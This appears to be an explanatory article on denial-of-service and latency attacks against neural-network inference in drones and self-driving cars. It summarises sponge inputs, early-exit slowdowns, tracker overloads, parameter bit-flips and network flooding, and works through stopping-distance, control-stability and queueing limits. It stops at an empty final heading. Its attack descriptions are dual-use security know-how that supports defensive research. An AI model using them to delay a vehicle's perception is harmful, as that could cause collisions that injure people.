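# Denial-of-Service Attacks on Real-Time Inference in Drones and Autonomous Vehicles

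## What is a denial-of-service attack on a drone's or vehicle's inference?

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable to whoever depends on it. The familiar kind sends a website so many requests that ordinary visitors get no reply. Drones and self-driving vehicles are vulnerable to a similar attack inside their control loops. They run neural networks many times a second to find the road, obstacles and traffic around them. Inference means running a trained network on a new input, such as a camera frame. An attacker who slows inference enough can cause a crash even if every output is correct, because the outputs describe a scene that has already changed.

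Delay alone can make a good driving model fail. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added fixed delays to the outputs of driving models that worked well in simulation. With 100 milliseconds (ms) of added delay or less, the cars completed at least 91% of their routes. With 200 ms, they completed at most about 8%, and collision rates rose to between 83% and 100%.

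### From a camera frame to the brakes

The chain of software from sensor to actuator (the steering motor, the brakes, a drone's propeller motors) is called the pipeline. For each camera frame, software first shrinks or crops the image to the size the network expects. A detector, a neural network trained to find objects, then proposes boxes around cars, people and signs, often several for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the duplicates. Next, a tracker matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames, so that a cyclist keeps the same identity across frames. A prediction stage estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and a speed that avoid all of them, and the controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

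A drone's pipeline is much the same until the last step. On many drones, a small separate flight controller keeps the aircraft level, while a second computer runs the neural networks and sends the controller positions to fly to. If inference is late, the drone tends to stay stable but follow an outdated instruction.

Resizing, the detector's network and the controller each take a nearly fixed time. A conventional network performs the same multiplications on an empty road as on a crowded one. NMS, tracking, prediction and planning generally do more work when the scene contains more objects. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) measured this effect in detectors of the time. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one, and its post-processing time rose almost in step with the number of objects it found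 (a correlation of 0.98). For YOLOv3, which makes a fixed number of guesses in a single pass, the correlation was 0.43, and total time barely changed between city, residential and road images. *COLA* (2023) measured Baidu's driving software, Apollo, and found that end-to-end delay rose with the number of vehicles within 25 metres.

Some networks are designed to save time by doing less computation on easy inputs. An early-exit network, for example, stops as soon as an intermediate answer seems confident enough. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can remove these savings by supplying inputs that the network never treats as easy.

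Real driving software is more complex than a single chain. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) maps one configuration of Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. One branch estimates the vehicle's position and must finish within 20 ms. In parallel, a timer starts the detection and tracking branch every 100 ms. The branches meet at the planner, and another timer runs the controller every 30 ms. The controller therefore issues about three commands for every round of perception. If perception falls behind, the controller can keep issuing commands, but they rely on increasingly old information about the road.

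Delays also arise between the stages. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran Autoware on a full-size vehicle and measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision, of which about 369 ms was spent passing messages between programs. An attacker who wants to delay braking can look for a target in this message passing as well as in the neural networks.

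### What counts as late

Latency is the time from when an input arrives to when the result is ready, and end-to-end latency runs from sensor to actuator. Throughput is the number of results per second. A system can have decent throughput and poor latency, as an assembly line can turn out a car a minute while each car takes a day to build. In He and Shi's vehicle, the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) delivered a scan every 100 ms, but a decision took more than half a second on average, so about five newer scans had arrived by the time the software decided how to respond to one.

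A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful to the control loop. Slack is the time left over when the result is ready:

$$S = d - f$$

Here $d$ is the deadline and $f$ is the time at which the computation finishes. Negative slack means a missed deadline. For example, the driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) has a budget of 50 ms per cycle. Perception takes about 16 ms and the fast part of the controller takes less than 0.5 ms, which leaves roughly 33 ms of slack. An attacker would have to roughly triple the perception time to make the system miss a deadline.

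Engineers also track reaction time and data age for a whole pipeline. Reaction time is how long a new event takes to affect the output. Data age is how old the sensor reading behind the current output is, so it shows when a controller is acting on outdated sensor data. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) covers methods for analysing both measures in ROS 2, the messaging software that Autoware runs on.

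A good average latency does not ensure that every frame meets its deadline, because time saved on one frame does not make up for a late result on another. Liu and colleagues cite a requirement of less than 100 ms per task for a car at 40 km/h. In their measurements, LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, averaged 82 ms but took as long as 340 ms. Even if only 1% of frames missed the deadline, a camera running at 20 frames a second would produce a late result every five seconds on average.

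Engineers therefore try to plan for worst-case execution time, the longest a task can take on given hardware. On a simple processor, they can often calculate a useful bound. On the chips in a self-driving vehicle, where many programs compete for processors and memory, Yano and Azumi argue that a single fixed bound is far too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin can still be too low. Reserving time for the worst case also wastes time on most frames. LaneNet finished within 160 ms on more than 95% of runs, so a reservation of 340 ms would usually leave about 180 ms unused.

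A common compromise is to estimate how often a task will exceed some limit, and to accept the limit if that happens rarely enough. This works less well against an attacker, because the estimate comes from ordinary driving, while the attacker looks for a rare scene that requires a lot of computation and presents it repeatedly. Yano and Azumi object to the method even when there is no attacker. They argue that the scene largely determines how much computation is needed, so engineers should model that part as a function of the scene and use probability only for the remaining variation.

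### Flooding and work amplification

The load on a processor depends on how many inputs arrive and how much work each of them causes. If $\lambda$ is the number of inputs per second and $C$ is the computing time per input in seconds, then

$$U = \lambda C$$

is the utilisation, the fraction of the processor's time that the arriving work demands. A camera that delivers 20 frames a second, each needing 30 ms, gives a utilisation of 0.6. Above 1, the backlog grows without limit.

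Flooding raises $\lambda$. If an attacker doubles the number of inputs to 40 a second, utilisation rises to 1.2. Work amplification instead raises $C$, by making an input of ordinary size require far more computation than usual. If each frame needs 60 ms, utilisation is again 1.2, even though the camera still delivers its normal 20 frames a second. A filter that counts inputs can stop the flood but will let all the amplified frames through. Amplification can also do harm without a backlog, since a single 60 ms frame misses a 50 ms deadline.

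Gu and colleagues measure amplification by dividing the processing time of the attacker's input by the median for harmless inputs, matched for model, hardware and similar conditions. Matching is necessary because a busy junction or a larger image also takes longer to process, even without an attack. A large ratio can still mean a short delay. If a stage normally takes 0.1 ms, making it 100 times slower adds only about 10 ms.

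Web servers have long had the same weakness, because a short, valid piece of text can make a badly designed search rule do an enormous amount of work. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks, using inputs designed to increase time and energy use. A text of 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 ms to 6 seconds, and language models often needed about 30 times their usual time and energy. The best sponge images raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3%, in a simulation of a chip that saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) later cited 3% as the maximum for the original attack on image classifiers and said they could not reproduce the original results.

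Attacks can slow translators more than image classifiers because a translator's output can vary in length, so an attacker can make it run for longer. An image classifier receives a picture of fixed size and does a fixed number of steps, so an attacker can only reduce the savings that some hardware makes by skipping zeros. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that evenly coloured images leave fewer zeros inside the network and work about as well as carefully optimised ones. Ordinary graphics processors generally multiply the zeros anyway, so this attack doesn't slow them. On a vehicle that uses one, the stages around a conventional vision network are a better target than the network itself.

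### How this differs from jamming and from fooling the network

Radio jamming also denies service, but it attacks the signal. A jammer drowns out satellite navigation or a drone's control link with noise, so the data never arrives and the processor may have less to do than before. Flooding can leave the link working. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) describes attack traffic that competes with genuine messages at a roadside unit, a fixed station that relays data between vehicles. The genuine messages can still get through, but they wait in a queue first and arrive late and at irregular intervals. A vehicle can detect missing messages with a simple timeout, but detecting late ones requires synchronised clocks and a check on how long ago the sender created each message.

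Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns attacks that cause wrong outputs, such as a sticker that makes a detector overlook a stop sign. Security researchers call these attacks on integrity and class delay as an attack on availability. A delay attack can leave every label and box unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may not notice it. In practice the categories overlap. Gu and colleagues describe DeepSloth, an attack that keeps early-exit networks running past the point where they would normally stop. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, DeepSloth also lowered its accuracy by 75% to 99%.

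### Where an attacker can get in

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | How the delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A spot in the camera's view, or brief contact with the lens; usually detailed knowledge of the detector | A printed, projected or stuck-on pattern adds work to each frame |
| The network link | Radio range, or a route into the network that the vehicle uses | Extra traffic holds up genuine data |
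| Messages from other vehicles | A compatible radio and, where vehicles check signatures, valid credentials | Shared sensor data adds work for the receiving vehicle |
| A program on the same computer | The ability to run code on the vehicle | The program competes for processors and memory |
| A shared server | An account, or a way to make other clients send more work | Requests from the vehicle wait behind others |

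An attacker can attack inference through the scene a drone or vehicle observes, without breaking into its systems, but this takes a lot of preparation. In an independent test by Monteuuis and colleagues, summarised by Gu and colleagues, none of four published attacks on detectors carried over to a different version or size of the YOLO detector, so the attacker had to know exactly which model the victim was running. An attacker who only sends excess traffic over a network link does not need to know this, because the traffic takes up capacity whatever model is running.

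A program on the vehicle's computer can delay the neural network without sending it anything. Liu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of YOLOv3's running time rose from 2% of the mean when it ran alone to 15% when it ran alongside a second network under the default scheduler. The second network was ordinary software, and a malicious program could compete harder for computing resources. Local access can also allow subtler damage. Gu and colleagues report an attack that flipped 31 bits of a detector's stored parameters and increased its latency by up to 71.6 ms, about 20 times the normal latency.

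When vehicles share a server, an attacker can slow a victim's inference without any contact with the victim. Some vehicles and devices handle easy images themselves and send the doubtful ones to the cloud. GateDrain, another attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, makes ordinary images look doubtful. It raised demand on the cloud service by a factor of 2.16. When the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile latency of harmless requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. This latency is the time within which 99% of the requests finish.

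An attacker may also tamper with the model before it is installed, through a supplier, an outsourced training job or a public download site. In simulations of zero-skipping hardware, te Lintelo and colleagues raised a trained network's energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% by changing its parameters directly, using less than 1% of its training data. The increase is modest, but the attacker does not need to be near the vehicle, and the extra energy use continues until someone repairs or replaces the model.

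## How late can a result be before the vehicle or drone is unsafe?

The simplest limit comes from stopping distance. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed $v$, and $t$ is the time between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold. The vehicle covers $vt$ in that time and then needs a further $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, where $a$ is its deceleration. Both distances must fit within $R$, the range at which its sensors can detect the obstacle:

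$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \le \frac{R}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop. With 40 m of clear view, it has 21.25 m to spare, which it covers in about 1.4 seconds. A drone at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m, and if it can see only 8 m ahead, it has about 0.18 seconds. Small changes in the situation move these figures a lot:

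| Situation | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| Car at 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², 40 m of view | 1.42 s |
| The same car at 20 m/s | 0.33 s |
| The same car at 15 m/s on a slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 0.17 s |
| The same car at 15 m/s on a dry road, with a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s | 0.44 s |
| Drone at 10 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², 8 m of view | 0.18 s |
| The same drone at 5 m/s | 1.29 s |

This time has to cover the whole pipeline and the brakes. After the average delay of 522 ms that He and Shi measured, the car in the first row would have about 0.9 seconds left, minus the time the brakes need, for an attacker to use up. The fast drone would crash before the 522 ms had passed.

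Exceeding the limit even slightly can cause a serious collision. If braking starts $\delta$ seconds too late, the vehicle hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2av\delta}$. For $\delta$ = 0.1 s, the car in the first row hits at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) and the fast drone at 4 m/s.

The formula omits several things that shorten the time available. Brakes take time to build up force, and a tracker may need detections in several frames before it confirms an object. Rain or glare can reduce a detector's range. The formula also covers only braking, but many drones avoid obstacles by moving sideways.

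Mandaokar and Rinner worked out the limit for a drone that swerves, in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026). If the drone must stay a distance $r$ from an object that approaches head-on at speed $u$, the tolerable delay is

$$t \le \frac{R - r}{v + u} - \sqrt{\frac{2r}{a}}$$

where $a$ is now the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone takes to move aside by $r$. With a clearance of 0.8 m and the same speed, acceleration and view as before, the fast drone has 0.27 seconds to start swerving around a fixed obstacle. If the object approaches at 5 m/s, it has 0.03 seconds. Real drones have slightly less, because a quadrotor has to tilt before its propellers can push it sideways, a delay that *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds to its own calculation of maximum speed.

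Without an attack, processing is often a small part of the total time needed to avoid an obstacle. Mandaokar and Rinner's radar-guided drone needed about 14 ms to process each radar frame and 75 ms from first detecting an object to issuing the command to avoid it, but 330 ms to move out of the way. They also compared sensors using a formula from *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), which analysed how much delay a fast robot can tolerate among fixed obstacles. With a sensing range of 2 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², a delay of 7 ms allows a top speed of 3.49 m/s, and a delay of 26 ms allows 3.38 m/s. An attacker who adds only a few milliseconds would therefore barely reduce the safe speed. By the same formula, adding 300 ms to a 15 ms system would cut the safe speed from 3.44 to about 2.3 m/s, and a drone that kept flying at its old speed would hit the obstacle.

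### Frame budgets and physical deadlines

Perception researchers usually aim to process each frame in 30 to 100 ms. These targets mostly match how often sensors deliver data. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces an image every 33 ms, and many lidars complete a scan every 100 ms. Meeting the targets prevents a backlog but does not ensure that the vehicle can stop in time. The fast drone could process every frame within 100 ms and still crash. The car in the first row could take many times longer than 33 ms and still brake in time.

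The drone crashes because an obstacle can appear just after the camera has taken a picture. If the software takes $T$ seconds per frame and starts a new frame only when it has finished the last, the next picture can come almost $T$ later and its result another $T$ after that, for a total delay of almost $2T$. At 100 ms per frame, that is almost 200 ms, which is over the drone's limit of 0.18 seconds. If there were no other delays, an attacker would have to make a 100 ms detector about seven times slower to use up the car's 1.4 seconds, but a 30 ms detector only three times slower to use up the drone's limit.

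Some drones have far more time. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera-based collision-avoidance system for drones that could reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m and a larger vertical-take-off aircraft at 525 m. In head-on encounters, this left at most 14.35 and 13.12 seconds respectively to react, including time to manoeuvre. An extra second of inference would use about 7% of that time, but it would be several times the entire limit for a drone flying at 10 m/s with 8 m of view. A manufacturer therefore has to derive the deadline from the vehicle's operating speeds, sensors and surroundings. Gu and colleagues add that the harm from a late result also depends on the planning horizon and the fallback.

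Speed is the one quantity in the formula that a vehicle can change quickly. Solving for $v$ gives the fastest safe speed at a given delay:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aR}$$

If the drone's results took half a second, it could still stop within 8 m by flying at 8 m/s instead of 10. This only works if the software measures its own delay and slows the drone before the obstacle appears.

### How delay makes a steady vehicle swing

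Delay can be dangerous even on an empty road, because driving requires continual small corrections and late ones can be hazardous. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, simulated driving models failed with only 200 ms of added delay, which stopping distance does not explain.

A car keeps to its lane through a feedback loop in which software measures how far the car has drifted and steers it back. If the car sways from side to side once every two seconds and the steering responds one second late, the correction for a drift to the left takes effect when the car has already swung to the right. The correction pushes the car further right, so each swing can be larger than the last.

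Engineers describe this effect as phase lag, the delay expressed as a fraction of one swing. A delay of $\tau$ seconds at a frequency of $f$ swings per second produces a lag of $360 f\tau$ degrees, so the one-second delay above gives 180 degrees. Loops become unstable well before a delay alone reaches that point, because the vehicle's own inertia already adds lag. The extra lag that a loop can absorb is its phase margin $\phi_m$, measured at the frequency $f_c$ where a disturbance returns around the loop at its original size. For an ordinary loop, the longest tolerable extra delay is

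$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\phi_m}{360 f_c}$$

With a phase margin of 45 degrees, a loop with $f_c$ = 0.5 swings per second can tolerate up to 250 ms of added delay, but one with $f_c$ = 5 can tolerate only 25 ms. A drone needs fast loops like the second to stay balanced, which is a good reason to give the drone a separate flight controller.

Designers can allow for a delay that they know in advance. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) describes a common industrial practice in which the software always applies a command at the start of the next control period, even if the command is ready early. This keeps the delay constant, so engineers can choose the controller's settings to suit it. However, 97% of the industrial controllers in a 2001 Honeywell survey, cited in the same paper, used a simple design with no compensation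 for delay. An attack makes the delay longer and variable, so a design that allows for one fixed period may fail too.

### Why missed deadlines in a row do more harm

When a controller misses a deadline, the actuator can hold the last command or drop to zero. The software can abandon the late computation and start again with fresh data, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. In every case, the vehicle goes without a fresh correction for at least one period.

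If a system is unstable without control, its error grows in each period that passes without a correction. Maggio and colleagues analysed one such system, comparable to a self-balancing scooter, whose error grows by about 10.5% every 10 ms without correction. After five missed deadlines in a row, the error has grown by 65%. If the same five misses are spread out, the controller can shrink the error after each one.

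Maggio and colleagues calculated how many consecutive misses this system and an electric power-steering motor could have while remaining provably stable:

| Actuator during a miss | Late computation | Unstable system, 10 ms period | Steering motor, 0.01 ms period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds last command | Abandoned | 5 | 2 |
| Holds last command | Finishes, next one skipped | 2 | 1 |
| Holds last command | Finishes, next one queued | 0 | 0 |
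| Drops to zero | Abandoned | 1 | Any number |
| Drops to zero | Finishes, next one skipped | 1 | 17 |
| Drops to zero | Finishes, next one queued | 1 | 1 |

The choice of policy can matter more than the number of misses. If the voltage is set to zero when a deadline is missed, the motor remains stable in the mathematical sense after any number of misses, because its currents settle on their own, but it isn't steering the car. In later work with a colleague on bursts of missed deadlines, Cervin and Maggio argued that engineers should also check how well a system performs during a burst and how it recovers.

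Deadline misses tend to come in bursts. Maggio and colleagues point out that when an input makes a computation slow, the next input is likely to resemble it and cause another miss. They were writing about ordinary faults and overloads, but the argument applies at least as well to an attacker's sticker that stays in the camera's view for several seconds.

### Guarantees that allow some misses

Many controllers can cope with an occasional missed deadline. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) defines a system as weakly hard if it can tolerate a precisely specified pattern of missed deadlines. The best-known form is the $(m,k)$ guarantee, which requires at least $m$ of any $k$ consecutive computations to finish on time. Many later papers use similar notation to mean at most $m$ misses in any $K$, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

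The length of the window matters as well as the proportion of misses. A guarantee of at most one miss in any 10 runs and a guarantee of at most 10 misses in any 100 runs both allow a 10% miss rate. But if the computation runs every 100 ms, the second guarantee allows 10 misses in a row, or a full second without a new result. An attacker who can choose when to strike would cause all 10 in a row as the vehicle approached an obstacle.

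Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, tested patterns of missed deadlines on a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. The controller ran every 5 ms, and they made it miss up to three of any five consecutive deadlines. During a miss, the motor held its last command and the software abandoned the late computation. They ran 100 trials per setting. When each permitted miss had a 50% chance of occurring, a standard controller designed without regard to misses kept the pendulum upright in 23% of trials. It did better, at 52%, when every permitted miss occurred, so a higher miss rate was not always more harmful. Controllers designed for the miss pattern kept the pendulum upright in at least 99% of trials in both settings.

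The standard controller also did well, at 96% to 97%, when the motor dropped to zero and late computations could finish. A tolerable number of misses therefore applies only to a particular combination of machine, controller and overrun policy. A weakly hard analysis also assumes that misses stay within a limit, so designers still have to show that an attacker cannot cause more. Reserving processor time for the controller is one way to do this.

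### How much denial of service a controller can survive

De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, proved that a control system remains stable if attacks on its communications are infrequent and short enough, and they gave a way to calculate the limits. Within those limits, the system remains stable however the attacker times the attacks, even if the timing is neither random nor periodic.

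Their proof starts from a linear model of the machine:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + w$$

Here $x$ is the machine's state, such as its position and velocity, $u$ is the control command, and $w$ is bounded disturbance and noise. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $B$ describes how commands change it. Without an attack, the controller regularly measures the state and sends $u = Kx$, with the matrix $K$ chosen to keep the system stable. During an attack, no measurement or command gets through, and the actuator holds the last command it received.

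De Persis and Tesi assume that, in any period of length $L$,

- the number of attacks is at most $\eta + L/\tau_D$
- the total time under attack is at most $\kappa + L/T$

In the long run, attacks therefore start no more than once every $\tau_D$ seconds on average and block communication for no more than a fraction $1/T$ of the time. The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ allow for temporary bursts. The system remains stable if

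$$\frac{\Delta_*}{\tau_D} + \frac{1}{T} < \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1 + \omega_2}$$

where $\Delta_*$ is the longest wait between attempts to communicate during an attack.

The right-hand side comes from comparing how fast the system's error shrinks and grows. While communication works, a measure of this error shrinks at a rate of at least $\omega_1$, and during an attack it grows at a rate of at most $\omega_2$. If attacks take up a fraction $p$ of the time, the error shrinks overall when $\omega_2 p < \omega_1(1-p)$, which gives $p < \omega_1/(\omega_1+\omega_2)$. The term $\Delta_*/\tau_D$ accounts for the time lost after each attack ends, while the system waits for its next attempt to communicate. Retrying more often during an attack shortens this wait, so the system can tolerate longer or more frequent attacks.

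In the worked example of an unstable system, the right-hand side is about 0.032. If the controller retries every 10 ms and attacks start every two seconds, the first term uses up 0.005 of that, so each attack can last about 54 ms. This limit is cautious, so an attacker who exceeds it may or may not succeed. A different choice of $K$ raised the share of time that attacks can be active with stability still guaranteed from about 3% to about 10%, and in simulation the system remained stable with attacks active about 42% of the time.

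A stable car could still drift into oncoming traffic during a long burst and return to its lane afterwards. The theorem also bounds how large the error can get, but that bound grows exponentially with the burst allowance $\kappa$. An engineer would have to compare the error with the lane width and also check the stopping distance.

The model's assumptions fit a blocked network link better than a slow neural network. In the model, data either gets through or doesn't, and De Persis and Tesi leave the effect of delays to future work. A slowed detector delivers results that describe an old scene, and acting on them can be worse than holding the last command. The model's controller also measures the full state directly, whereas a car has to infer much of it from images. Finally, the model assumes linear dynamics, which real vehicles don't have, though *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems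 under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2014) extended the approach to nonlinear systems.

### A simulated attack at an intersection

A closed-loop test, in which late outputs drive a simulated vehicle, makes it easier to see whether a slow detector causes a crash. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one at an intersection with traffic lights. The study dates from August 2023 but appeared online only in May 2025. The CARLA simulator produced the camera images, and the SUMO simulator controlled the surrounding traffic and the lights. The car's detector, Pix2Seq, writes out the position and type of each object as a sequence, as a language model writes text, until it produces an end symbol. The attack slows the detector by delaying that symbol. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows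 the detector in full and can put a sticker on the camera or beside the road.

Detection normally took about 0.1 seconds but took 3.0 to 3.5 seconds under attack, so the car processed about 12 images in a 40-second drive instead of 400. At 15 m/s, a car travels 48 m in 3.2 seconds, which is more than the 40 m of visibility in the stopping-distance example.

In the test where the car had to respond to a vehicle ahead, it crashed in all 40 runs with the sticker on the camera. Chen and colleagues observed no crashes without the attack. The car's software tried to compensate for old data by predicting where other vehicles had moved, but the researchers note that such predictions usually extend only about two seconds ahead. In the traffic-light test, the attacked car drove through a red light without slowing down, but the researchers do not give the attack's success rate for this test.

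An attack's timing should matter more at traffic lights than behind another vehicle. The signal was green for 20 seconds and red for 15. If the detector reads the lights correctly but 3.2 seconds late, the car acts on the old colour for 3.2 seconds after each change, or up to 6.4 seconds if it has to wait for the next image. It would run the red light only if it reached the intersection during that time after a change to red, which is 9% to 18% of the signal's cycle. After a change to green, the same delay would only make the car start late. Chen and colleagues state that an effective attacker must carefully choose both the attack's strength and its starting time, but they applied the maximum delay and did not compare starting times, so their experiments do not measure how much good timing helps an attacker.

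Chen and colleagues' crash tests also do not isolate the effect of delay. The sticker made the detector report objects incorrectly as well, and those errors may have caused some of the crashes. Delaying correct detections by three seconds would have separated the two causes. It would also help to know the shortest delay that causes a crash, since 3.2 seconds is far longer than most of the limits calculated above. Chen and colleagues describe no independent safety controller that could have braked when the detector stopped responding on time, so their 100% crash rate applies to a car without one. SlowTrack and SlowPerception, two attacks that overload the tracker with false objects, also caused crashes in simulation, so the danger is not confined to detectors like Pix2Seq.

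## What happens when inputs arrive faster than they can be processed?

Suppose a computer needs 20 ms for each input, so it can process 50 a second. If inputs arrive at random moments, some will arrive before the computer has finished the previous one and have to wait, even if the computer is idle much of the time. Queueing theorists call this an M/D/1 queue, which means random arrivals (M, for "memoryless"), a fixed processing time (D, for "deterministic") and one processor.

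The average wait $W$ depends on what a new input finds when it arrives. The processor is busy with probability $U$, the utilisation, and the job in progress has on average half of its processing time $C$ left. The queue also holds $\lambda W$ inputs on average, and each of them needs $C$ seconds. Therefore

$$W = \frac{UC}{2} + \lambda W C \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{UC}{2(1-U)}$$

The $1-U$ at the bottom makes the wait rise sharply near full load:

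| Inputs per second | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.5 ms |
| 30 | 0.6 | 15 ms |
| 40 | 0.8 | 40 ms |
| 45 | 0.9 | 90 ms |
| 48 | 0.96 | 240 ms |
| 55 | 1.1 | Grows by about 100 ms every second |

An attacker can do harm without pushing utilisation above 1. Raising the rate from 30 inputs a second to 48 adds 225 ms to the average wait, and a drone that flies at 10 m/s and sees 8 m ahead can tolerate a total delay of only about 180 ms. At 55 inputs a second, the computer falls behind by five inputs every second. Each takes 20 ms to process, so the delay grows by 100 ms per second and reaches a full second after 10 seconds.

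Uneven processing times make the wait longer. If nine inputs in ten take 10 ms and the tenth takes 110 ms, the average processing time is still 20 ms and utilisation at 30 inputs a second is still 0.6. But the average wait rises from 15 ms to 49 ms, because many inputs get stuck behind a slow one. An attacker who can make a few inputs slower to process therefore needs a smaller flood.

The formula is only an approximation for cameras, which deliver frames at regular intervals. A single camera sending 45 evenly spaced frames a second would cause no waiting, since each frame would be finished before the next arrived. Above 50 frames a second, the backlog would grow as fast as with random arrivals. Regular arrivals can also be worse than random ones. If three cameras each take 10 frames a second at the same instants, the second frame always waits 20 ms and the third waits 40 ms, although utilisation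 is only 0.6.

### How long a backlog lasts

A backlog can outlast the flood that caused it. If a flood with utilisation $U_f$ lasts $T$ seconds, it leaves $(U_f - 1)T$ seconds of unfinished work. When the load returns to its normal utilisation $U_n$, the computer has only $1-U_n$ of its time free to catch up, so the backlog takes

$$T_{\text{drain}} = \frac{(U_f-1)\,T}{1-U_n}$$

seconds to clear. After 10 seconds at 55 inputs a second, a computer that normally handles 30 a second needs 2.5 seconds to recover. One that normally handles 45 a second needs 10 seconds. If the flood had been 100 inputs a second, recovery would take 25 seconds and 100 seconds respectively.

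Delays from short bursts can accumulate. Suppose a computer can process 50 inputs a second and normally receives 45, but an attacker raises the load to 100 for one second in every five. Each burst adds one second of work to the backlog, and the computer clears only 0.4 seconds of it before the next burst. The delay grows by 0.6 seconds per cycle, even though the load is normal 80% of the time.

### Old frames or missing frames

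These calculations assume that the software keeps every input. Real buffers have limited space, and the rule for using that space largely determines how a flood affects the vehicle. A first-in-first-out queue processes the oldest input first and, in its simplest form, rejects new ones when it is full. A keep-latest buffer holds one waiting input, which each new arrival replaces.

For a computer that needs 20 ms per frame, 10 seconds into a flood:

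| Buffer | Wait at 55 frames a second | Wait at 100 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out, unlimited | 1 s | 10 s |
| First-in-first-out, 50 places | About 1 s | About 1 s |
| First-in-first-out, 5 places | About 0.1 s | About 0.1 s |
| Keep-latest | Up to 18 ms | Up to 10 ms |

Once a limited buffer is full, its size doesn't affect how many frames it loses. The computer can process only 50 frames a second, so a full buffer loses 9% of frames when they arrive at 55 a second and half when they arrive at 100. A longer queue only makes the frames that are processed older. With a 50-frame queue, a car travelling at 15 m/s would steer using an image taken 15 m back. A keep-latest buffer would lose the same share of frames but stay nearly up to date.

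Many systems fall between these extremes. ROS 2, the messaging software that Autoware uses, by default keeps the last 10 messages for each subscriber and delivers the oldest first. At 55 frames a second, a program that had fallen behind would receive frames at least 160 ms old.

Keep-latest buffers suit data such as positions and camera frames, where a new reading makes the old one obsolete, but they could let a routine message overwrite a one-off warning of emergency braking. They also give little protection when an attacker's inputs share the buffer with genuine ones. If 30 genuine inputs and 270 false ones arrive each second, the computer picks up 50 of the 300, and only about five of those are genuine. The vehicle then gets genuine data every 200 ms on average instead of every 33 ms. A separate buffer for each source prevents false inputs from overwriting genuine ones, though the software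 must still share its processing time fairly between the buffers.

### Age of information

Latency alone doesn't reveal missing frames, because a frame that the software never processes has no latency. Age of information does. It is data age tracked at every moment, including the gaps between results:

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current time and $u(t)$ is when the sensor produced the newest data the receiver has. The age grows by one second every second until a newer result arrives, then drops to that result's latency.

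With 30 evenly spaced frames a second and a latency of 20 ms, the controller's data is between 20 and 53 ms old, and 37 ms old on average. If an attack leaves only one frame a second, the latency can still be 20 ms, but the data will be up to 1.02 seconds old just before the next result arrives. A monitor that tracked only latency would not detect the problem.

Sending data more often makes it fresher only up to a point. If inputs arrive at random, wait in a first-in-first-out queue and take 20 ms each to process, the average age of the data is about 120 ms at 10 inputs a second, 59 ms at 30 and 115 ms at 45. The data is old at the lowest rate mostly because the controller is waiting for new data to be produced, and at the highest rate because new data waits in the queue.

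### When accepting packets takes all the time

An overloaded computer normally keeps producing results at its maximum rate. In receive livelock, it produces none because it spends all its time accepting packets and has no time left to process them.

Livelock happens because accepting a packet also takes processor time, often at a higher priority than ordinary programs. When a packet arrives, the network hardware interrupts the processor, which stops its current work to copy the packet into memory. If this takes 20 microseconds per packet, 25,000 packets a second use half the processor's time. A program that needs 20 ms of processing per frame then takes 40 ms, so 30 frames a second produce a utilisation of 1.2. At 50,000 packets a second, accepting packets uses all the processor's time and the program doesn't run.

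Modern operating systems reduce the problem by checking the network hardware at intervals when traffic is heavy, instead of responding to every interrupt. Several processor cores also help if the flood occupies only one of them. But if a program receives every packet and then discards the unwanted ones, the system has already done much of the work of processing them. A rate limiter, such as a token bucket, therefore needs to discard excess packets before they reach the program.

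### A flood that stopped collision warnings

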